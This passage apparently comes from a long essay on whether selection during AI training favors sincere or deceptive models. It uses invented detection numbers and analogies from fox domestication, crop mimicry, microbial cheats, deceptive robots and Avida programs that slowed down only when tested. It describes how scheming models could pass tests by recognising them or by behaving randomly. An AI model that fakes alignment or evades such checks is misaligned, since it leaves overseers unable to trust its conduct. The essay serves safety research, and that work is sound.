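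The experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues show that a model's score can rise while its conduct elsewhere steadily worsens, even without any planning by the AI. They don't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar, because the researchers put these characters into the model themselves.

Their mathematical analysis also suggests that selection can change the balance between motives that earn equal reward. They consider an AI model that mixes several fixed ways of behaving, while training continuously adjusts how often it uses each one. If two of them earn the same top reward, the one that starts out more common pulls further ahead as long as worse alternatives remain. Training would therefore increase an early advantage for either a friendly disposition or a scheming one.

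### What faking costs

Even when tests cannot distinguish a sincere variant from a faker, the faker may do worse because faking takes effort and sometimes fails. Another illustration with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose that sincere variants keep the same number of copies from one round of selection to the next. In each round, fakers gain *b* = 0.10 by exploiting people undetected and pay *c* = 0.02 to keep up the act. Developers catch a faker with probability *q*, and it then loses *L* = 1, which is as many copies as a sincere variant has. On average, the number of fakers grows by a factor of

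1 + *b* − *c* − *qL* = 1.08 − *q*

Fakers therefore spread only if *q* is less than (*b* − *c*)/*L*, or 0.08. Developers can stop them from spreading by catching one faker in twelve per round.

If developers catch only one in twenty fakers, *q* is 0.05 and the fakers gain 3 percent per round on the sincere variants. Fakers that start at 1 percent of the population must grow 99-fold relative to sincere variants to reach half, which takes about 156 rounds (1.03¹⁵⁶ ≈ 100). A company that released four models a year would need 39 years for that many rounds, but a training program can make 156 updates in a single run. Small advantages therefore matter much more during training than in competition between finished products.

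This calculation can predict later rounds, unlike the Price equation on its own, partly because there are only two types. As *A stochastic version of the Price equation* explains, the average of two types describes the whole population, so the result of one round is enough to calculate the next. The forecast also assumes that *b*, *c*, *q* and *L* never change, that fakers produce only fakers, and that the population is large enough for luck not to matter. With only a few variants, a single faker might take over or vanish by chance.

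Developers can change all four numbers. They can lower *b* by limiting what an AI gains from exploiting people, and raise *c* by using tests that are harder to pass insincerely. They can raise *L* by discarding a caught faker's whole family of models instead of one version. With *L* = 5, they need to catch only about one in 60 fakers per round.

Stricter checks can backfire if they also reject sincere variants. Suppose developers catch 10 percent of fakers in each round but wrongly reject 3 percent of sincere variants, and rejection sets both groups back equally. Fakers then shrink by 2 percent per round and sincere variants by 3 percent, so fakers still become more common relative to sincere variants. To prevent this, the rejection rate for fakers must be more than 8 percentage points higher than the rate for sincere variants. A developer who responds to a scandal by rejecting anything slightly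 suspicious may therefore do nothing to discourage faking.

The chance of detection may also depend on how common fakers are. If developers catch 2 percent of fakers when they are rare, and this rises steadily to 14 percent as they take over, fakers spread until they make up half the population, where *q* is 0.08. Honest and deceptive variants then coexist, and developers who relax their checks because fakers have become rare let them spread again.

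In real AI development, *c* may be quite low, because the extra reasoning for scheming may take little effort for an AI that already understands its situation well. That understanding also lowers *q*. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of behavioral alignment tests. Estimating *q* is particularly hard because developers can count the fakers they catch but not the ones they miss. They can get a partial estimate by planting models trained to fake friendliness and counting how many their tests catch, though a faker that arose without such training might be harder to catch.

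## What breeding for tameness did to animals

The best-known attempt to breed animals for friendliness began in the Soviet Union in 1959. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev wanted to know why so many domestic species share features such as patchy coats and drooping ears. He suspected that people had bred all of them for tameness and that the other features had come with it. To test this, he bred silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, only for tameness. Lyudmila Trut continued the work at the same institute in Novosibirsk after Belyaev died in 1985. The breeders judged their foxes by behavior alone, much as developers mostly judge AI models, but other researchers have since measured what changed inside the animals.

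### How Belyaev and Trut selected the foxes

*Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) reports that Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month from the age of one month, an experimenter offered each pup food while trying to stroke it. The staff ran this test both in a cage and in an enclosure where the pup could approach either the person or other pups. At seven or eight months, they assigned each fox to a class. Class III foxes fled or bit when touched. Class II foxes put up with handling but showed no friendliness, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation, some foxes were so eager for contact that they whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, and the staff added an "elite" class for them.

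In later years, the staff allowed no more than about 5 percent of males and 20 percent of females to breed. They did not train the foxes and kept contact brief, so that any change would come from inheritance. They also gave pups to foster mothers and transplanted embryos between mothers with different temperaments. They concluded from such experiments that genes accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people.

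These figures help explain why the foxes changed so quickly. If tameness follows a bell curve, parents chosen this strictly are on average about 1.7 standard deviations tamer than their generation. If their offspring keep 35 percent of that advantage, average tameness rises by 0.6 standard deviations per generation, or six standard deviations over ten generations. This assumes that selection stays as strict and the inherited variation does not run out.

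Elite foxes made up 2 percent of the sixth generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut puts the share at 18 percent in the tenth generation, 35 percent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations.

The institute also kept foxes that it did not select for behavior, and it bred a third line for aggression. Fur farms usually get rid of very aggressive foxes, so the institute started this line in 1970 to preserve the trait (Johnson, Wittgenstein and colleagues, 2015, *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*). The breeders chose foxes that reacted most fiercely and became hostile while a person was still far away. All three lines live in captivity, so captivity alone cannot explain the differences between them.

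The tame foxes were friendly to people, but not always to each other. Pups tested in groups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention. The breeders had not selected them for how they treated other foxes. Likewise, an AI company that rewards a model for pleasing its users is not selecting for how the model treats anyone else.

### Changes that nobody selected for

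Tame foxes had lower levels of corticosteroids, hormones that help the body respond to stress. Trut reports that after 12 generations their resting level was slightly more than half that of a control group, and that it had halved again after 28 to 30 generations. The tame foxes' brains also contained more serotonin, which is thought to inhibit aggression. Their pups began to fear unfamiliar things at nine weeks or later instead of six, so they had more time to bond with people.

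Later experiments tested how the foxes responded to stress. In *Effect of selection for behavior on the blood glucose level in foxes* (2026), Gulevich, Shikhevich and colleagues shut eight females from each line in animal carriers for ten minutes. Cortisol, the main corticosteroid in foxes, rose in the aggressive and unselected females but not in the tame ones. In *The expression profile of genes associated with behavior, stress, and adult neurogenesis* (2023), Alexandrovich, Antonov and colleagues had a person hold male foxes for 15 minutes. Cortisol rose in all three lines, but least in the tame one, so tame foxes can still be stressed, though less easily.

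The foxes' DNA changed too. *Red fox genome assembly identifies genomic regions* (2018) found 103 regions where one of the three lines had lost genetic diversity or the lines had diverged. The tamest foxes carried a version of the gene SorCS1 that was absent from the aggressive line. But Anna Kukekova, who led the research, cautions in *Sequenced fox genome hints at genetic basis of behavior* (2018) that no single gene accounts for tameness.

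The breeders never measured cortisol when choosing which foxes to breed, yet it fell as the foxes became tamer. In terms of the example of the company choosing among 100 variants, the foxes probably differed much more in how calm they were than in how well they could pretend to be calm. Pretending would be hard for a frightened fox, because it would have to recognize the test and suppress the urge to flee or bite every month from the age of four weeks. This explanation is an inference, since the experimenters did not look for foxes that were only pretending.

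Tame behavior and low stress hormones do not always go together. Alexandrovich and colleagues note that researchers bred rats by roughly the same criteria as the foxes. After more than sixty generations, the tame and aggressive rats no longer differed in their hormonal response to stress, possibly because the aggressive rats had adapted to people.

Calmness also differs from genuine friendliness, which has to withstand temptation. Several tame foxes escaped from the farm for days, and all of them came back. But Trut thinks they probably could not have survived in the wild, so returning was in their own interest.

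AI development resembles the fox experiment in that people control reproduction and keep only a few candidates. But a language model can write in the voice of almost any character, so it can easily sound friendly, and it may recognize a test. Belyaev also selected only for tameness, whereas AI companies select for ability too, including the ability to understand people. Measurements of a model's internal computations might serve as a counterpart to the cortisol test. Cortisol was informative partly because the breeders had not selected for it, which supports Mallen's idea of keeping some checks out of training.

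### The domestication syndrome

The *domestication syndrome* is a set of traits that supposedly distinguish domestic animals from their wild relatives. Besides tameness, it usually includes white patches, floppy ears, curled tails, shorter faces, smaller teeth and brains, and less seasonal breeding.

In 2014, Adam Wilkins, Richard Wrangham and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that these traits have a common origin in the neural crest, a group of cells that migrate through the embryo and form many tissues. These include pigment cells, much of the front of the head, and the adrenal medulla, the part of the adrenal gland that produces adrenaline (Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright, 2021, *The neural crest cell hypothesis*). If breeding for tameness favored animals with slightly fewer of these cells, or with cells that migrated more slowly, the animals might be less easily alarmed and also have white patches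 and smaller jaws.

Johnsson and colleagues reject the neural crest hypothesis as a unified explanation of domestication. The hypothesis also does not directly explain the foxes' low cortisol, because cortisol comes from the adrenal cortex, which does not develop from neural crest cells. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) instead attributes the shared traits to changes in how domestic animals reproduce.

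Other researchers doubt that there is a syndrome to explain. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the 1880s. Foxes there were already unusually friendly, and some had white patches or floppy ears. A promoter of the fur trade sent 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. Lord and colleagues argue that a trait belongs to the syndrome only if it appears or spreads quickly once selection for tameness begins, is more common in the selected population, and is most common in the tamest individuals. In the fox experiment and seven other domestic species, they found no proposed trait that met all three conditions.

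| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

These figures make floppy ears a poor example of a trait that changed because people bred for tameness, although they are the usual one. White patches and curled tails did become much more common, but Lord and colleagues point out that chance can cause large differences between small breeding populations. They also note that foxes raise their tails when excited, so a curled tail may just reflect excitement around people.

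*Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) accepts some of these points about the foxes' origin but objects that the three conditions are too strict and exclude features found in nearly all domestic animals. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply that the idea is intriguing but that its supporters have not met the burden of proof. Lord and colleagues have the stronger argument about the foxes, because no one has shown that the tamest foxes are the most likely to have the other traits. The main result still holds, however, since the three lines clearly differ in behavior and stress hormones.

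The foxes' history matters more for the comparison with AI, because Belyaev strengthened a friendliness that some of his foxes already had. When his group tried to do the same with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and the researchers gave up. Mallen and Shlegeris similarly argue that training can strengthen only what an AI model already tries. The foxes' rapid progress is therefore encouraging only about models that start out with friendly tendencies.

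Biologists also disagree about what domestication is. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) reject definitions based on human control, partly because 76 to 83 percent of the world's dogs are not under human control. They define domestication as evolution in response to an environment people have created, and call a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself anywhere else. This definition includes house sparrows but excludes horses.

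Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, also reject definitions based on control but find this one too complicated. They point out that it makes a species' status depend on its predators. Cats used to live deep in the forests of upstate New York, for example, but became rare there as coyotes multiplied, so under this definition the coyotes' return would have made the cats more domestic. Spengler and Oliveira were replying to a comment by Kosovsky and colleagues, who think domestication is too important to treat mainly as a matter of definition.

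Boudry and Friederich's argument depends on the older idea that people control reproduction. If we extended the 2025 definition to software, an AI that copied itself between data centers without permission would still be domestic, because it could not survive without computers that people built and powered. We could not infer from its being domestic in that sense whether the AI was friendly.

### Reactive and proactive aggression

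Wrangham, a primatologist, distinguishes two kinds of aggression. *Reactive* aggression is an immediate, emotional response to a threat or frustration, as when a cornered fox bites. *Proactive* aggression is planned and relatively calm, as when male chimpanzees patrol the edge of their territory and kill a neighbor they find alone. Wrangham argues that domestication mainly reduces the reactive kind. *Neural crest cell genes and the domestication syndrome* (2022) also explains tameness as reduced reactive aggression.

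Selection against reactive aggression can leave planned aggression intact because the usual tests do not provoke it. Reaching into a fox's cage, for example, frightens a nervous animal but gives a calm one no reason to attack. The two kinds of aggression also depend on partly different brain circuits. In experiments on cats, stimulating one part of the hypothalamus produced hissing and defensive attack, while stimulating another produced the quiet stalking and biting that cats use on prey. A weaker stress response might therefore reduce reactive aggression without affecting planned aggression.

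*Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025) reports that domestication usually changes how easily a behavior is triggered rather than removing it. For example, researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of people. The birds became calmer and more tolerant of one another, but were just as motivated to perch and bathe in dust.

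Wrangham thinks people are unusually low in reactive aggression and high in proactive aggression. He proposes that early human groups planned the killing of violent bullies, which removed hot-tempered men and favored those who could plan and cooperate in a killing. The hypothesis is difficult to test because it concerns prehistory, but it describes how selection could make a species gentler in daily life without reducing its capacity for planned violence.

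The comparison with AI is loose, since a language model has no adrenal glands and may have nothing like an animal's fear or rage. But developers' tests can have a similar limitation. If a company insults its models, tempts them with trick questions and drops any that respond badly, it selects against misconduct that is easy to provoke. A scheming model would have no reason to respond badly, so it would probably pass. The fox experiments measured responses to people and to restraint, not planning, so they do not show that breeding for tameness increases planned aggression.

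### Weeds that pass for crops

Farmers have also bred plants that merely look like the crop they want. Barnyard grass, a common weed in rice fields, usually spreads outward and has reddish stems, so people weeding by hand can recognize and remove it. Plants that happened to grow upright, with green stems, were easier to mistake for young rice and more likely to survive. In some regions the weed now closely resembles rice until it flowers. Biologists call this resemblance *crop mimicry*, or Vavilovian mimicry after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov. In 2019, Ye and colleagues used the genomes of plants in the Yangtze basin to estimate that the rice-like form emerged there about a thousand years ago.

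A machine can select for mimicry as well. Farmers used to separate flax seeds from weed seeds by winnowing, which sorts seeds by how far they travel in a current of air. A weed called false flax evolved seeds that travel about as far as flax seeds, so farmers sowed both the next year.

Crop mimicry is deception without intent, and careful weeding improved it, much as imperfect safety tests could favor AIs that evade them. But barnyard grass seeds itself and farmers want none of it, whereas most AI variants spread only if somebody chooses to copy them, so they must seem useful as well as harmless. Models with publicly available weights are somewhat more like weeds, because their developers cannot remove every copy.

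Vavilov proposed that rye also began as a weed in fields of wheat and barley. Wild rye has small seeds that fall to the ground when ripe. By harvesting and resowing their grain each year, farmers favored rye plants with larger seeds that stayed on the stalk, the traits they wanted in a cereal. In places with poor soil or harsh winters, where rye grew better than wheat, they eventually began to plant it on purpose.

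Barnyard grass could pass as rice by changing its stems, without producing grain that anyone wanted. Rye could pass the farmers' sorting only by becoming more useful to them, so it became a crop. AI models face both kinds of test. A model has to become a better programmer if its programs must pass new and correct tests, but one that is rewarded for sounding caring may learn to sound that way without becoming more caring.

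The first kind of test is much harder to design for friendliness. Whether rye kept its seeds on the stalk could not depend on whether farmers were watching, but a model might behave well only when observed.

### Signals that exploit human care

Some animals influence people by appealing to their instinct to care for the young. In 2009, Karen McComb and colleagues recorded cats purring when they were seeking food and when they were not, then played the recordings to people at equal volume. Even listeners who had never owned a cat found the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant. These purrs contained a high-pitched sound resembling a cry or a meow. When the researchers removed it, listeners judged the purrs less urgent. McComb and colleagues suggested that the sound exploits mammals' sensitivity to the cries of their offspring.

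Like these cats, flattering chatbots such as HH succeed by appealing to preferences that people already have. But a cat that purrs for food usually does want food, so the purr, unlike HH's praise, need not deceive anyone.

There is also little evidence that people bred cats for this purr. Individual cats may learn to exaggerate it when they find it works. Reinforcement learning from users' ratings is closer to that kind of learning than to breeding, because it adjusts a single model based on which responses people reward.

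A 2013 study of shelter dogs by Bridget Waller and colleagues comes closer to selection among variants. Dogs that more often raised their inner eyebrows, which makes the eyes look larger and more puppy-like, found homes sooner. Adopters chose among dogs as users choose among AI assistants, and an appealing expression helped some dogs get chosen. The expression does not show that a dog is dangerous or unkind, and it may be unrelated to how the dog will behave at home. If it is unrelated, choosing by expression does not worsen the average temperament of the dogs chosen, but misses a chance to improve it.

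## Experiments on cooperators and cheats in microbes, robots and digital organisms

Bacteria and simple programs can pass through a thousand generations in months, so biologists use them to study when individuals that help others lose out to *cheats*, which benefit from others' cooperation without contributing their share. Most of these cheats don't deceive others, but they are relevant to AI because a friendly system may also be at a disadvantage against a less friendly rival.

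### A public good in a test tube

*Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that often infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, needs iron but cannot directly absorb most of the iron around it. It releases molecules called siderophores, which bind the iron and make it usable. Any nearby cell with the right receptor can then take up the iron, including mutants that make no siderophores. Siderophores are therefore a *public good*, meaning that the producer uses its own resources to make them and the cells around it also benefit.

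West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, describe how to test whether a microbial trait is cooperative. If it is, producers should outgrow nonproducers when each type grows alone, and nonproducers should outgrow producers when the two grow together. A mixed population can therefore lose a trait that would have made all its members better off.

In 2004, Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling tested what decides whether cooperators or cheats win. The cooperator was a strain that makes the main siderophore, which colors its colonies green, and the cheat was a white mutant that does not make it. Each population occupied 12 tubes and began with equal numbers of both strains. They started every tube from a single clone in some populations, so each cell's neighbors were of its own type, and from two clones in others, which often put cheats next to cooperators. *Relatedness* here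 means how much more likely than chance a cell's neighbors are to share its version of the trait.

They also varied how much the tubes competed with each other. In half the populations, they pooled the tubes before drawing the next generation, so a tube that grew more cells contributed more. In the other half, every tube supplied the same number of colonies, however many cells it grew. If a green tube grows 200 million cells and a white tube 100 million, two thirds of the next generation is green after pooling, but only half is with equal quotas.

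The experiment ran for about 42 generations, with four populations for each combination of conditions. Cooperators did better when relatedness was high and when the researchers pooled the tubes, and relatedness mattered less under equal quotas. Together these effects explained 94 percent of the variation in how common cooperators were at the end. Cooperators gained ground in only one of the four combinations, cheats gained in two, and the fourth showed no significant change.

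A model by the biologist Steven Frank predicts this pattern. It gives the level of cooperation that selection should settle on, as a share of an individual's resources:

cooperation = *r*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *ar*)

Here *r* is relatedness and *a* is the proportion of competition that takes place among neighbors. If *r* is 0.75, individuals should put 75 percent of their resources into cooperation when *a* is 0 and 23 percent when *a* is 0.9. When *a* is 1, individuals compete only with their neighbors and should put nothing into cooperation, even though those neighbors are close relatives.

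Cheats also spread in patients. West and Griffin report that during long lung infections, *Pseudomonas* strains stop making siderophores but keep absorbing those made by other cells. Once no strain makes any, they lose the ability to absorb them too. The cells then switch to a less efficient way of getting iron that they do not have to share. This switch is good evidence that cheating caused the loss of siderophore production, because bacteria that no longer needed to scavenge iron would not have needed another way to get it.

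### Cheats that nobody selected

*Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium, cooperates when it starves. Tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body, where a minority become hardy spores and many of the rest die. *MyxoEE-1*, a summary from Gregory Velicer's laboratory, describes 12 populations that lived in rich broth for 1,000 generations and never had to cooperate in this way. Each day the researchers moved 1 percent of every population to fresh broth. The bacteria gradually lost much of their ability to move in groups, build fruiting bodies and form spores.

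In work reported in 2000, Velicer, Lee Kroos and Richard Lenski then mixed some of these bacteria with their ancestor and starved them together. Bacteria from several lines were defective when they developed alone but produced more than their share of the spores in the mixture. Selection in the broth had stopped favoring cooperation but had not favored exploitation, since there was no fruiting body to exploit. Similarly, an AI developer could end up with a model that takes advantage of people just by no longer testing for whatever had prevented it.

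*Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports that the food that *Myxococcus* strains had grown on affected whether they cheated when they later starved together.

In a follow-up experiment, Velicer's group started three different cheats at 1 percent of a population and took them through five cycles of growth and starvation. According to *MyxoEE-2*, some cheats and cooperators coexisted, because a cheat does well only while there are enough cooperators to exploit. In other cases the cheats multiplied until the population crashed, which could eliminate the cheats while cooperators survived. Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'*, however, reports that most mixed populations died out completely.

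One population recovered when a cheat acquired a single mutation that restored its ability to form spores, and its descendants replaced the original cooperators. Francesca Fiegna and colleagues, who reported this in 2006, named the new strain Phoenix. It produced more surviving cells than either of the original strains, and the cheat it came from could not exploit it. The cheat had evidently kept most of the machinery needed for cooperation. But Phoenix was a single lucky case, and it arose only because the original cooperators had kept its ancestors alive.

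### Relatedness in social amoebae

The best evidence on relatedness comes from *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba that lives alone until it runs short of bacteria to eat. About 10,000 amoebae then gather into a slug, which crawls to a suitable place. The front fifth of the cells die to form a stalk, and the rest climb it and become spores. A cheat is a cell whose descendants make up a larger share of the spores than of the slug.

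*Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes how Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Joan Strassmann, David Queller and Sara Fox tested whether low relatedness leads cheats to evolve. They grew 24 lines, each descended from one cell, for 30 rounds. Each round, they harvested the spores and spread about a million together, so that any new mutant grew up among cells unlike itself. They then mixed each line with its ancestor. Data Strassmann has presented show that 18 of the 24 lines cheated the ancestor by a statistically significant amount. About a third of the descendants grown as pure clones could no longer form fruiting bodies.

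In *High Relatedness Is Necessary and Sufficient to Maintain Multicellularity in Dictyostelium*, Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues (2011) also measured how often such destructive cheats arise. They kept 90 other lines for almost a thousand generations each, starting every new colony from a single randomly chosen amoeba so that selection had little chance to act. No line lost the ability to form fruiting bodies in roughly 90,000 total generations, which implies, with 95 percent confidence, a rate below about one in 30,000 per generation. They conclude that regularly starting again from one cell powerfully stabilizes cooperation, because a new cheat's descendants soon end up in groups made up entirely of cheats, with no cooperators to exploit.

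AI companies do something similar when they choose one checkpoint and run millions of identical copies. The amoeba results fit Hendrycks's argument that kin selection would lead such copies to cooperate with each other but would not lead them to cooperate with people.

Restarting from few cells may not favor every kind of cooperation, either. *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits in an aggregative multicellular myxobacterium* (Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that took *Myxococcus* through ten cycles of growth, starvation, germination and hunting other bacteria, with either 1 percent or 15 percent of the cells carried over each time. Bacteria from the 1 percent treatment kept their ability to form spores and grew better in broth than their ancestors, but became worse at hunting and germinating. After four hours, none of the tested spores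 from that treatment had germinated, while all of those from the 15 percent treatment had.

All four activities are cooperative in this species, so selection protected some forms of cooperation and damaged others. The detailed measurements come from a few clones of one population per treatment, and even the 1 percent treatment carried over about 100,000 cells, far more than the single cell in the amoeba experiment. Still, the result is a reason not to treat friendliness in AI as one trait, since selection for one part of it could weaken another.

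### Partner choice, sanctions and policing

Relatedness can limit the spread of cheats without individuals having to detect them, as long as offspring stay near their parents. Other mechanisms require individuals to detect something, which differs from one mechanism to another.

Under *partner choice*, an individual decides whom to cooperate with before cooperating, so it needs a sign of how a partner will behave. *Dictyostelium* cells carry surface proteins that vary between strains, and they tend to stay with cells whose proteins match their own. This keeps out most strangers, but a new cheat that arises within the strain still has matching proteins. The cells rely on a label that usually accompanies good behavior rather than on the behavior itself. A customer who trusts an AI model because of its maker's name has the same problem if the latest version behaves differently.

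Chemistry can also exclude cheats without any recognition. Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues (2017), in *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron in soil*, studied *Pseudomonas* in soil and ponds, where different producers release different siderophores. A cheat can use only the siderophores that fit its receptors. The protection is incomplete because the cheats had genes for several kinds of receptor and could exploit any producer whose siderophore fitted one of them.

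*Sanctions* come later and respond to what a partner has done. Soybeans and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in root swellings called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. West and Griffin note that plants cut off supplies to nodules whose bacteria do not provide nitrogen. Toby Kiers and colleagues demonstrated this in 2003 by replacing the air around some soybean nodules with a mixture that contained almost no nitrogen. The rhizobia in those nodules were normal cooperators with almost no nitrogen to convert, but they reproduced only about half as much as rhizobia in ordinary air.

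The plant therefore needs to detect only how much nitrogen arrives and where it comes from, not which bacteria are cheats or why a nodule has failed. If a plant sanctions whole nodules, a cheat that shares one with productive bacteria can escape. Of the mechanisms here, this is the closest to what people could do with AI, because the partners are unrelated and one controls the other's supplies. But bacteria cannot fake the nitrogen a plant uses, whereas people often cannot tell whether the advice they receive is good.

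Sanctions can also disappear from a population in which everyone cooperates. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, analyze a repeated game in which each player can help the other at a cost. Players who copy their partner's last move can keep out players who never help. But when everyone helps, unconditional helpers do just as well as those who retaliate, so they can become common by chance, and players who never help can then invade. They also show that a model with only these three strategies overestimates cooperation, compared with one that includes every strategy that depends on the partner's last move. A remedy that works against the cheats a researcher thought of may therefore fail against others. Cheats can arise in many ways. According to *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, one screen identified more than 100 genes whose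 loss is predicted to let the amoeba *Dictyostelium* cheat.

In *policing*, members of a group stop one another from gaining at the group's expense. Honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers but usually spare the queen's, apparently telling them apart by smell. In rare "anarchistic" colonies, some workers lay eggs that the others remove less often, an example of selection favoring traits that evade policing.

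Some policing requires control over reproduction but no knowledge of who is cheating. Kuemmerli (2010) randomized reproductive success in groups of *Pseudomonas*, so cheats could not gain an advantage by growing faster than the siderophore producers beside them. Siderophore production then spread, although relatedness had not increased. Similarly, an AI company that gave its agents equal computing power whatever their individual scores would remove the reward for exploiting one another, but it would give up the chance to favor better agents.

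Policing can also be selfish. In another of Velicer's experiments, *Myxococcus* populations that evolved alongside a cheat became able to suppress it, and they protected their cooperative ancestor when all three grew together. But they had also become able to cheat on that ancestor, and they made fewer spores when no cheat was present. Using AI models to monitor other models carries a comparable risk if the monitors are selected mainly for success against the models they monitor.

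### Robots that evolved to withhold information

Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller's group studied honesty more directly, using robots that could find food, emit blue light and see one another's light. Small neural networks controlled the robots, and the researchers bred new networks from those of successful foragers. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) reports that useful signals evolved readily when robots in a colony were genetically similar and when the researchers selected whole colonies. When they selected individuals from colonies of unrelated robots, deceptive signals evolved, and the colonies found less food than they otherwise would have. These robots tended to emit light far from the food, while others were still attracted to the light.

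In *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) examined what happens to information that robots give away by accident. At first, the robots flashed at random. As they became better at finding food, more of them gathered around it, so the brightest area usually marked the food and helped others find it. Because the robots were competing for the food, selection soon favored those that did not flash near it.

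The robots never completely stopped giving information. As light became a less reliable sign of food, robots gained less from following it, so each robot also lost less by lighting up. Selection against lighting up weakened until mutation balanced it. Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* reports that after about 500 generations, about 60 percent of robots never lit up near food, while about 10 percent did so most of the time. A third were strongly attracted to blue light, and another third avoided it.

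*Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2011) reports further experiments, lasting 500 generations, in which highly related robots evolved signals that reliably marked the food, while unrelated robots did not. How often robots signaled was a poor guide to how reliable their signals were. Similarly, an AI that explains itself at length may be no more honest than one that says little.

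These robots were not aware of misleading others, so the experiments demonstrate deception only in the functional sense. The cause is unusually clear, because the same kind of robot evolved honest or misleading signals depending on who gained from the information. Relatedness also need not mean common ancestry. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes robots that learn from each other while in use and may reduce their own chance of survival to help robots with which they share information.

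### Programs that slowed down only during the test

In the clearest example of selection for passing a test, the computer scientist Charles Ofria accidentally bred programs that behaved differently when he examined them. Joel Lehman and colleagues include the case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), a collection of researchers' stories about evolving software. Ofria was working with Avida, a successor to Tierra in which programs copy themselves and can do so faster by solving small logical tasks. He wanted to study how the programs coped with frequent mutations separately from other improvements, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster.

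Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused, moved the mutant to an isolated test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. The programs' copying speed leveled off for a while, then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers and to resume once they were back in the main population.

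Ofria then supplied random inputs in the test, as in the main environment. Speeds leveled off briefly, then rose again. The programs were now using the random inputs to determine whether they performed the tasks that made them faster. A program that performed these tasks half the time had an even chance of appearing slow in the test and could still benefit from them later.

Repeating the test would have worked against this trick, since a program with an even chance of passing once would pass ten independent tests only about once in a thousand attempts. It would not have worked against the earlier trick, because a program that responds to a telltale input passes every time. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking how fast programs copied themselves in the main environment and removing any that copied faster than their ancestors.

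As a breeder, Ofria had complete control over reproduction and a precise measure of the trait, so the case is a strong objection to the idea that human control is enough. The case is also extreme, because the programs' success outside the test depended on the trait Ofria was trying to eliminate. Selection would not favor an AI that misbehaves only when unobserved unless the misbehavior, or something linked to it, helped the AI spread. Programs in Avida also constantly produced new mutants, so even an unlikely evasion had many chances to appear, as with resistant bacteria.

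### Conditions that recur

Across the bacteria, amoebae and robots, cooperation lasted when its benefits went mainly to others with the same disposition, or when another party removed the advantage of cheating. Only the second is possible between people and AI. Soybeans do it by withholding supplies from unproductive nodules, and Ofria did it by measuring his digital organisms' replication speed in the environment where they competed.

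Cheats also tend to do worse as they become common. Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues (2007) predict this under strong selection if cheats mostly meet other cheats, or if populations with more cooperators grow faster. The same might happen to deceptive AIs if they depend on a public good, the trust that honest AIs have earned. If users cannot tell the two apart, each deception they discover makes them trust both less. If users can trace a deception to the variant responsible, most of the harm falls on that variant, as it does on an unproductive nodule. In either case, a deception that nobody discovers does not harm the variant.

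## How competition between groups can favor cooperation

Cheats do better than cooperators within a group, but a group with many cooperators can outgrow a group with few. Biologists call simultaneous competition within and between groups *multilevel selection*. AI developers now run agents in teams, and the companies that build and use those agents also compete. Whether cooperative variants survive may therefore depend on which groups compete and who belongs to them.

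### Two teams of agents

In this example with invented numbers, two teams have 100 AI agents each. In the first team, 80 agents cooperate by sharing useful findings with their teammates, and in the second only 20 do. An agent that doesn't cooperate leaves 1 + 2*p* copies in the next round, where *p* is its team's share of cooperators. A cooperator leaves 0.2 fewer because sharing takes time. In the first team, each cooperator therefore leaves 2.4 copies and each other agent 2.6. In the second, each cooperator leaves 1.2 and each other agent 1.4.

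| | Cooperators before | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|
| First team | 80 of 100 (80%) | 192 of 244 (78.7%) |
| Second team | 20 of 100 (20%) | 24 of 136 (17.6%) |
| Both teams together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 216 of 380 (56.8%) |
| Same agents in one mixed population | 100 of 200 (50%) | 180 of 380 (47.4%) |

The share of cooperators falls within both teams but rises overall, because the team with more cooperators grows much faster. In a single mixed population, every agent benefits equally from the cooperators. The two types then differ only in that cooperators give something up to help others, so the cooperators' share falls.

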